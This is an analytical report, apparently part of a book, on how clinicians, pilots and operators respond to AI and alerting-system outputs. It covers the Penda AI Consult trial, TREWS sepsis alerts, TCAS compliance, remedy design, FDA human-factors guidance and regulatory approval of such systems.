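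A later trial of AI Consult at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), had more independent oversight. It had funding from the Gates Foundation, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the results. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

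The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) without it.

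After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool as without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is compatible with a large reduction or a slight increase. Before adjustment, the odds were higher with the tool, possibly because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, and another contributed 90 with the tool and 585 without. If failures were more common in clinics where a larger share of patients saw an officer with the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

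The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 91.8 per cent of them as at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians had followed 19.5 per cent of the advice fully, 57.3 per cent partly and 23.2 per cent not at all, and the panel considered only 28.4 per cent of their decisions justified. Taken separately, these figures suggest that clinicians wasted a lot of good advice. The trial's flow diagram gives more detail on the same alerts.

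| Panel's rating of the advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| All advice | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
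| Clinician's decision justified | 180 (92%) | 86 (15%) | 18 (8%) | 284 (28%) |

The panel nearly always approved when a clinician followed the advice fully and seldom approved otherwise. The diagram does not link the panel's verdicts to ratings of individual pieces of advice, but the totals show the minimum number of rejections. Clinicians partly followed 532 pieces of advice that were at least mostly safe. Even if all 86 of the justified partial responses were among these, the panel must have rejected the other 446. By the same reasoning, it rejected at least 188 of the 206 refusals of such advice. These rejections make up at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions, or nearly nine in ten. The figure of 28.4 per cent therefore mostly reflects how rarely clinicians followed the advice in full.

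There is some evidence that clinicians could tell safe advice from unsafe advice. They refused 40 per cent of the unsafe advice (17 of 42 pieces) and 22 per cent of the advice that was at least mostly safe. But they fully followed about a fifth of each kind, including nine pieces of unsafe advice. The sample of 42 unsafe pieces is also too small for a firm conclusion.

Partial following is the hardest result to interpret. Clinicians partly followed 70 per cent of the "mostly safe" advice and 47 per cent of the "definitely safe" advice, as one would expect if they were leaving out the doubtful parts. However, the panel rejected at least 212 of the 298 partial responses to "mostly safe" advice. Leaving out doubtful parts also does not explain why clinicians refused "definitely safe" advice more often than "mostly safe" advice (26 against 18 per cent). In addition, "partly" could mean that a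 clinician took only one suggestion out of five, or as many as four.

These ratings don't map directly onto the four-way table, because advice can be safe and appropriate even when the clinician made no error, as when an alert suggests another test that would be harmless but change nothing. A reviewer reading the record also may not know that the patient wouldn't pay for the test. Agweyu and colleagues don't report how often panel members agreed on these ratings, and the physicians in the 2025 study agreed only moderately on a similar task.

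The trial also reports no silent baseline, a period when alerts are generated but not shown to clinicians. Without one, we can't tell how many clinicians "followed" advice by doing what they already intended to do. To test the panel's verdicts, researchers could give the same notes, without the AI's advice, to a second panel and ask what its members would have done. If they often chose what the clinician chose, the first panel was probably treating the advice as the correct answer.

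### Why better decisions may not change outcomes

The panel also rated 2,000 visits from both groups. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. Some rough arithmetic shows how the plans could really have been better even though patients did no better.

In the 2025 study, the tool prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 50 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients, reducing the total from about 20 to 18.6. The trial was large enough to detect a fall from 20 to 10. Its estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, so it could easily have missed an effect of 1.4.

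Most errors in primary care do no lasting harm because many of the illnesses get better without treatment, according to Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Deaths and hospital admissions are clearer outcomes, but there were only 33 in the whole trial. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest change in them could require more than 100,000 patients. Some benefits, such as those of treating high blood pressure, also take longer than 14 days to appear.

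An outcome measure can count a good decision as a failure. In the 2025 study, 7.9 per cent of patients whose clinician prescribed an inappropriate medicine went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3 per cent of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they wanted. If a clinician rightly refuses an antibiotic for a cold, the patient may therefore return, and the trial counted a return with unresolved symptoms as a treatment failure.

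The ratings may also overstate how much decisions improved. Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, which would make a plan read better even if the patient left with the same prescription. The trial found no clear difference in whether feverish patients received antibiotics correctly, or in how clinicians handled malaria medicines and high blood pressure. But several of these comparisons involved few patients, so they don't rule out a real improvement.

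### Who responded to TREWS

The log of TREWS, the machine-learning sepsis system described earlier, records how quickly clinicians responded and what they decided. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, examined two years of records from five American hospitals. TREWS flags a patient with an icon and does not interrupt the clinician. A doctor or other senior clinician can open the alert and record whether the patient has sepsis, but is not required to.

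The system flagged 31,591 hospital visits. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 53 per cent of them within an hour, 73 per cent within three hours and 89 per cent eventually. Henry and colleagues note that response rates reported for other systems are typically between 6 and 45 per cent of alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one hospital system that used the Epic sepsis model acknowledged only 13 per cent of alerts in 2023. These percentages are not fully comparable, because clearing an alert is different from recording a judgement about a patient, and a longer window captures more responses.

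Clinicians often evaluated an alert without following it. They confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent of the visits they evaluated and dismissed the alert in the other 62 per cent. Henry and colleagues separately used patient records to identify who had sepsis. Their published figures are enough to reconstruct an approximate four-way table for the 28,243 visits that clinicians evaluated.

| | Records met the sepsis criteria | Records did not |
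|---|---|---|
| Alert confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 |
| Alert dismissed | about 2,200 | about 15,400 |

About seven in eight dismissals agreed with the records, so the override rate of 62 per cent alone would make the clinicians' judgement look worse than it was. But nearly half of the confirmations were for patients who did not meet the sepsis criteria. If the researchers had used clinicians' confirmations to measure the system's accuracy, they would have put its positive predictive value at 38 per cent, although only 25 per cent of flagged visits met the criteria.

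The criteria aren't an independent standard either, because they depend partly on whether clinicians ordered tests or treatment for a suspected infection. A doctor who confirms an alert is likely to place such orders, which makes the patient more likely to count as having had sepsis. Some of the dismissals counted against doctors in the table may also have been correct at the time, if the patient developed sepsis only later.

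### When responders differ from non-responders

A later study of TREWS by Adams and colleagues, as summarised by Physician's Weekly, covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for other differences, the death rate in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7 per cent, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

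The two groups differed in more than how promptly their alerts were confirmed, so the comparison does not establish that prompt confirmation saved these patients. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that a patient whose alert waited more than three hours may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team. Such a team could also be slow with fluids, antibiotics and everything else, whether or not there was an alert.

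Henry and colleagues found several differences of this kind. Clinicians who worked in the emergency department were about 22 per cent more likely to evaluate an alert within three hours, and so were those who had recently used TREWS. Clinicians were less likely to do so after a day with many alerts. When patients did have sepsis, clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts in the evening or at night, or if the patient lacked typical symptoms. The researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age and time of day, but the records don't contain everything a doctor notices at the bedside.

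Clinicians who confirmed an alert within three hours ordered antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner than those who dismissed it or did not evaluate it in time. Some of that difference is almost inevitable, because a doctor who has just recorded that a patient has sepsis will usually order antibiotics, while one who doubts it will wait. Comparing all prompt evaluations with all late or missing ones, whatever the verdict, reduced the difference to 1.12 hours. Even the remaining difference could reflect busier teams or less obvious illness in the cases with late or missing evaluations.

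The log also misses some responses. A doctor who saw the icon and ordered antibiotics immediately, without opening the evaluation page, would count as a non-responder. This would make the alert look less effective, because one of its successes would be in the comparison group.

A silent baseline would separate the effect of the alert from the effect of having an attentive doctor. At each hospital, TREWS ran in the background before staff could see it, so that the technical team could check the number of alerts. Data from that period could have shown how soon doctors treated flagged patients without seeing an alert. Randomly assigning patients or wards to visible or silent alerts would be stronger, because it would also rule out other changes over time as the cause. Another reason to want such a trial is that two of the researchers and Johns Hopkins University can receive income from the company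 that licensed the system.

### Pilots' responses to collision-avoidance advisories

Some responses can be read from operational records, without users having to log them. When TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to climb or descend, radar shows what the aircraft did next. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), a study by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, used radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to see whether crews followed these advisories.

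Drozdowski and Michalski report in *What's Going On Up There?* that the study covered nine million flight hours and classified only 38 per cent of advisories as followed. In 58 per cent, the crew either did not follow the advisory or manoeuvred in the opposite direction. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, puts the share of opposite manoeuvres alone at 34 per cent.

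The result depended heavily on when the researchers measured compliance. Twelve seconds after the advisory, many more crews were following it, so some of the apparent refusals were late responses. Even then, crews were not flying almost a third of advisories correctly. A late response can still be dangerous in a situation that may last less than half a minute, but it has different causes from a decision to disobey.

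Pilots' own accounts are more favourable than the radar study. *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who reported not following 15 per cent of advisories and responding in the opposite direction to 6 per cent. Some pilots may not have realised, or may have forgotten, that they first moved the wrong way. Those who answered may also have been more careful than the rest, and they flew in many parts of the world, whereas the radar study covered one region. The radar study gives a better estimate of how often crews respond wrongly because it doesn't depend on memory or willingness to admit a mistake.

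But *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* states that it did not examine the reasons. The survey did ask for reasons, and the main one, accounting for 45 per cent, was that the crew could see the other aircraft. The pilots' association IFALPA, quoted by FlightGlobal, warns crews not to assume that the aircraft they can see is the one on the display. Confidence in having seen the right aircraft also contributed to the collision near Reagan National.

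A compliance rate is a better measure of response quality for resolution advisories than for sepsis alerts. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) states that pilots must follow the system immediately, even when it contradicts air traffic control. The rule removes the conflict that the Tupolev crew faced over Überlingen. It also lets a reviewer judge each response without first deciding whether the advisory was necessary. No such rule exists for sepsis alerts, and it would be a bad rule because most of those alerts are false.

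The radar analysis found that an average of 50 aircraft a day flew for longer than the rules allow with TCAS set to give traffic advisories only. Their crews could not receive a resolution advisory, so the compliance rate does not include them.

Airlines can get a more detailed record from the data their own aircraft store in flight. IATA, the airlines' trade association, has published guidance with EUROCONTROL on using these data to measure compliance, and planned to add the results to a shared dashboard in 2025. An airline also knows who was flying, unlike a researcher with radar tracks. If it finds that a crew descended after a TCAS instruction to climb, it can ask them about it within days, while they still remember what they saw and heard.

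## From findings to design and approval

If the crew who descended tell their airline that they were obeying the controller, the airline can retrain crews to put the advisory first. If they say that a radio call drowned out the advisory, making it louder might help more than training. Teams that study AI outputs also have to pick a remedy that fits the cause, watch for side effects and measure whether people respond better afterwards.

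### Choosing a remedy

| Cause | Remedy | Side effect | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking costs the user too much | Make the check quicker or easier | Users may check so often that other work suffers | Share of outputs checked, and errors in the other work |
| Acting costs too much for an alarm that is usually false | Raise the alarm's threshold | More misses | Real problems dealt with in time, including those that no longer trigger the alarm |
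| The recipient cannot act on the output | Send it to somebody who can | It interrupts that person, and nobody screens it first | Time from output to decision, and the new recipient's other work |
| Too little time | Warn earlier, or add staff at busy hours | Earlier warnings may be less accurate, and extra staff cost money | Share of users who respond before the last useful moment on busy shifts |
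| Bad moment | Hold the output until a break in the work | Delay | Time to respond, counted from when the model produced the output |
| Many earlier false alarms | Improve the model, then tell users how each warning turned out | Users may trust the new version too much | Responses to right and wrong outputs, separately, over months |
| Many earlier right outputs, so users stop checking | Let users practise with wrong outputs | Users may start refusing right ones | Wrong outputs followed and right outputs refused |
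| No response is worth its cost | Withdraw the output | The true alarms go too | Real problems found without it, and responses to the remaining alarms |

The best remedy can differ between wards that use the same alarm. In the earlier example, a sepsis alarm sounded for 114 of every 1,000 patients, and 16 of those alarms were true. Suppose raising the threshold cuts the sensitivity from 80 to 60 per cent and increases the specificity from 90 to 97 per cent. The alarm now sounds for 41 of every 1,000 patients, 12 of whom have sepsis, so its PPV rises from 14 to 29 per cent. The next table shows how the nurse's best response depends on her own costs, and what the hospital then gains in points per 1,000 patients.

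| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients nearby (a check costs 1 point) | Checks every alarm: 1,486 | Checks every alarm: 1,159 |
| Patients far away (a check costs 4 points) | Ignores every alarm: 0 | Acts on every alarm: 1,055 |

Raising the threshold helps where patients are far away, because the nurse starts responding to alarms. Where patients are nearby, she was already checking every alarm, so the hospital mainly loses four true alarms. If the hospital could reduce the loss from each distant check to 1 point, perhaps with a video link to the bedside, it would gain 1,486 points on both wards, minus the price of the link.

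A hospital that does raise the threshold should keep running the old one in silent mode. Otherwise it will have no record of the four patients whose alarms no longer sound, and the response rate will improve even if care gets worse.

After the collision near Reagan National, the NTSB (2026) recommended several remedies of this kind to the FAA. It asked for conflict alerts that reflect the severity of the conflict, and for training on the alerts once the FAA has improved them. Training controllers on the old alerts would not have fixed their main fault. The NTSB also wants traffic advisories to state the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative height, and whether it is climbing or descending. Pilots could then find the other aircraft sooner, although a longer message takes longer to hear.

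Graded alerts might teach controllers to ignore the lowest grade, so the FAA would have to count responses to each grade separately. Two other recommendations would help the FAA judge the results: a public database of close encounters between aircraft, and a log entry, with reasons, whenever a tower combines another position with the local controller's. Researchers could then compare close encounters before and after the new alerts were introduced, at times when the towers had similar staffing.

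Penda could not tell which of its changes worked. To find this out, a team that can wait should introduce its changes one at a time, on different wards in a random order.

### Where decisions enter the process and drop out

Medical device makers test such changes as part of a longer process. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes this process in its guidance to manufacturers, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), which covers user research, task analysis, risk analysis, early tests and final validation. The FDA revised the guidance in August 2026 without fundamentally changing what it expects of validation, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

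User research includes interviews and contextual inquiry, which FDA suggests doing with a similar product already on sale. This research can capture users' decisions if the observer also records what happens when nobody touches the product. An observer who notes only button presses will miss the nurse who hears an alarm and continues dressing a wound.

In task analysis, the team breaks the use of a product into steps and asks what could go wrong at each. In FDA's example, the user of a blood glucose meter inserts a test strip, pricks a finger, applies the blood, waits, reads the number and interprets it. In the seventh and last step, the user "decides what action to take next". Without that step, the analysis would fully cover how to operate the meter but not whether a user with low blood sugar eats.

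The third stage, *use-related risk analysis*, lists what users might do wrong and the harm that could follow. A *critical task* is one that could cause serious harm if a user does it wrongly or not at all. FDA counts failing to act on a device's information as a hazard when the interface design causes the failure, so the list can include an ignored sepsis alarm. Because the probability of a use error is very hard to estimate, FDA advises manufacturers to rely mainly on the severity of the harm. This is sensible for deciding which tasks to test, but it allows a manufacturer to complete the analysis without working out how many false alarms a nurse will hear before the first true one.

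A manufacturer might exclude all deliberate refusals from its analysis by classing them as *abnormal use*. According to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, the 2026 revision defines this as a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and is beyond any further reasonable control through the user interface. If a quicker way to check an alarm would have led a nurse to respond, her deliberate dismissal of it was not beyond reasonable control and should stay in the analysis.

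*Formative* tests evaluate unfinished designs. Remedies are easiest to compare at this stage because the team can still change the product. FDA warns that participants may be unrealistically well trained, capable or careful, which could hide the behaviour the team is looking for.

*Validation* tests the final design with representative users, who have to perform every critical task. FDA's rules for these sessions are stricter than those for an ordinary usability test. Participants must not think aloud, because people don't do so at work. The test should include distractions, competing alarms or other tasks if they could affect how people use the device. The team defines success for each task in advance and interviews participants afterwards about every error.

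A test can still miss the decision to act in three ways. First, the wording of the task can make the decision for the participant, as "respond to the alarm" does. Second, the test may not measure timing, because FDA wants it measured only when the team has defined the task in advance as time-critical. Third, the tester may use a *knowledge task*, asking what a participant understands instead of watching what she does. FDA intends knowledge tasks for warnings that are hard to stage, such as never using a device in oxygen-rich air. They would be a poor test of whether people verify an alarm, because the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message gave the right answer in a questionnaire.

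After release, manufacturers can learn from complaints and databases of harmful events. These sources rarely include ignored alarms, because a nurse has no reason to report an alarm she dismissed without consequences. To study these decisions, manufacturers need to log every output and the user's response to it, and occasionally observe staff on the wards.

### What 15 participants can show

FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients. If a problem affects a proportion *p* of users and the *n* participants are a random sample of them, the chance that at least one participant shows the problem is

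1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 15 participants, the chance that at least one encounters a problem is 79 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁵) if the problem affects 10 per cent of users, and 26 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁵) if it affects 2 per cent.

| Share of users affected | Chance of seeing it with 15 participants | Participants needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 2% | 26% | 149 |

A small study in which no participant makes a certain error is weak evidence that the error is rare. If none of 15 participants makes it, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 18 per cent.

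FDA does not rely on this formula, because people differ in how likely they are to encounter a problem and one problem can make another more or less likely. It cites a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, who had 60 people use the same software and then drew random groups from them. Groups of 15 found an average of 97 per cent of the known problems, and never less than 90 per cent. The known problems were only those found in the tests themselves, so any problem that the set tasks could not reveal would be missing from both the groups' findings and the total.

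The formula has the same weakness, because its *p* is the share of people who would show the behaviour *in the test*, which may have little to do with the share who show it at work. In the chemical plant, nine of the twelve operators left pump 3 running on the night shift, but all twelve had switched pumps in the vendor's test. If each had been as likely to ignore the warning in the test as on shift, the chance that none of them would ignore it would have been 0.25¹², or about one in 17 million, so bad luck can't explain the result. The moderator had asked them to deal with the warning, which made *p* close to zero, and testing 1,000 operators would hardly have helped.

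Recruitment can also hide a problem. Suppose night staff make up a fifth of all users, and a problem affects half of them and nobody else. It affects 10 per cent of users overall, but a test with 15 day-shift participants cannot reveal it. A team with a limited budget will often learn more by adding competing tasks and a night-shift group than by adding participants to an undemanding test.

### What regulators ask for

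A second guidance, in force since August 2026, determines whether a manufacturer has to show FDA any validation results. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, explains how manufacturers sort their products into three categories. A modified product falls into Category 1 if its interface, users, uses, setting, training and labelling stay the same, and the manufacturer then submits only a conclusion and a short summary. Category 2 covers products with no new or affected critical tasks, and some products that have such tasks but are simple, familiar and adequately protected against error. These need a written justification. All other products fall into Category 3 and need a full report with a validation test.

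One of FDA's examples for Category 1 is software that detects growths in the digestive tract. The manufacturer has changed the detection algorithm but not the screen, so a short statement is enough. But a new algorithm can change how often the software's marks are right, which can change how closely doctors look at the marked spots and the rest of the image. A manufacturer could argue that the change affects the interface, because the 2016 guidance counted alarm logic as part of the interface, but FDA's example suggests that it does not.

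The categories concern what manufacturers send to FDA, and manufacturers must still validate their designs. In *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical*, Lenz (2026) also expects reviewers to ask for test results that a manufacturer thought it could leave out. Even so, a modified product can pass FDA review without any new evidence about users' decisions. For a Category 3 product, a simulation is usually enough, since FDA asks for tests in actual use only when a simulation would be inadequate.

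The international standard IEC 62366-1 sets out a similar process for medical devices, which starts with describing the users and their setting and ends with a test called summative evaluation. Under the standard, not acting can also be a use error. The summative evaluation can take place in a simulation, so a manufacturer can meet the standard without evidence from real work.

Some medical software never undergoes these tests. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (version of 29 January 2026) explains which programs American law does not treat as medical devices. A program has to meet four criteria: the first three are that it must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not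 rely primarily on the software.

In FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because the user is unlikely to have time for such a review. Under FDA's guidance before 2026, such software automatically failed the third criterion, according to the National Law Review. A program that estimates a patient's general risk of heart disease may be exempt from FDA oversight, while one that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is not. A sepsis alarm would almost certainly count as time-critical.

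This puts the most urgent outputs under review, but FDA's reasoning covers only part of the problem. FDA says that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. In the experiments described earlier, time pressure could also make people rely on a system less. FDA's definition of automation bias includes following wrong advice and failing to act because there was no prompt, but it doesn't include ignoring a correct prompt.

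Software that meets all four criteria needs no evidence about users' behaviour. FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth. Such a test could show that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, but this would not establish that they do so in practice. In the simulated intensive care unit, physicians did not look significantly more at the AI's explanations when its advice was dangerous.

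Nuclear regulators come closer to testing the decision itself. NUREG-0711, which NRC staff use to review control room designs, includes an *integrated system validation*. Trained crews use a realistic simulator of the finished control room, with its real procedures and staffing levels, to handle normal operation, accidents and instrument failures. Reviewers examine the effects on the plant and the crew's actions, workload and understanding of the situation. An applicant would probably not pass if crews ignored an important alarm. But the crews know they are being assessed, and a few days in a simulator cannot expose them to months of false warnings. The NRC therefore also expects plants to monitor human performance once the control room is in use.

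For airliners, rule 25.1302 of the American and European certification codes requires the manufacturer to show that trained crews can safely use the equipment for all its intended tasks. Information must suit the urgency of the task, and crews must be able to manage errors reasonably expected in service. Manufacturers can support their case with analysis, simulator sessions, flight tests or similarity to already approved equipment. A new kind of alert would probably need tests with pilots, while similarity might be enough for a familiar one. The rule does not require data from airline service, such as the radar recordings used to find how often crews depart from TCAS advisories.

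The European aviation regulator, EASA, published additional guidance in 2024 for machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. In it, EASA asks developers to match explanations to the user's expertise and the time available. The guidance is not binding, though EASA has since begun to turn it into formal specifications. A developer could follow it using evaluations done before the system enters service.

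Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems in many industries to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their outputs correctly, disregard or reverse an output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. The article doesn't require a test of whether people use these abilities, so a provider could probably comply by pointing to an override button, clear instructions and training material. The operator who leaves pump 3 running has all of these. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

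None of these texts makes evidence of appropriate action in real work a general condition of approval. One practical reason is that nobody can collect such evidence before a product is in use. Regulators could approve a product on the basis of simulation, then require a count of users' responses to its outputs, with a silent baseline, during its first months.

### Judging someone else's study

Approval therefore does not show a hospital or plant how people will respond to an AI system, and published studies often do not either. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, reviewed research published up to February 2025. Of the 20 studies with relevant results, eight had tested a system live or prospectively, and seven had only run it on past records. Usability testing was inconsistent.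 Successful adoption had more to do with links to the patient record, fit with the work and clinicians' involvement than with the algorithm's performance alone.

Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues worked with a panel of 151 experts to develop DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting early live studies of medical AI. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers who follow it should report how much each user was exposed to the system, how often users agreed with it, and when and why they departed from its recommendations. They should also report changes to the system during the study, errors and any resulting harm, usability, and how users' performance changed with practice.

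The guideline tells researchers what to disclose and sets no standard for the results. A two-week trial on one quiet ward could follow it perfectly. A reader who wants to know whether people will act appropriately on an output can ask these further questions:

- Did participants have other work to do, and were they free to ignore the output?
- Were the outputs wrong about as often as in real use, and had participants used the system long enough to know it?
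- Does the count include outputs that nobody answered or saw?
- Do the results separate right outputs from wrong ones?
- Was there a comparison with people who did not see the output?
- Who judged the responses, and did they already know the outcome or the AI's advice?
- What happened to the participants' other work?
- Is the version in the study the one now on sale?

A study can be useful without meeting every criterion. An experiment in which doctors respond to written cases, with no other work competing for their attention, may show which of two messages they understand better, but a hospital should not use it to predict how many of those messages doctors will answer during a night shift.
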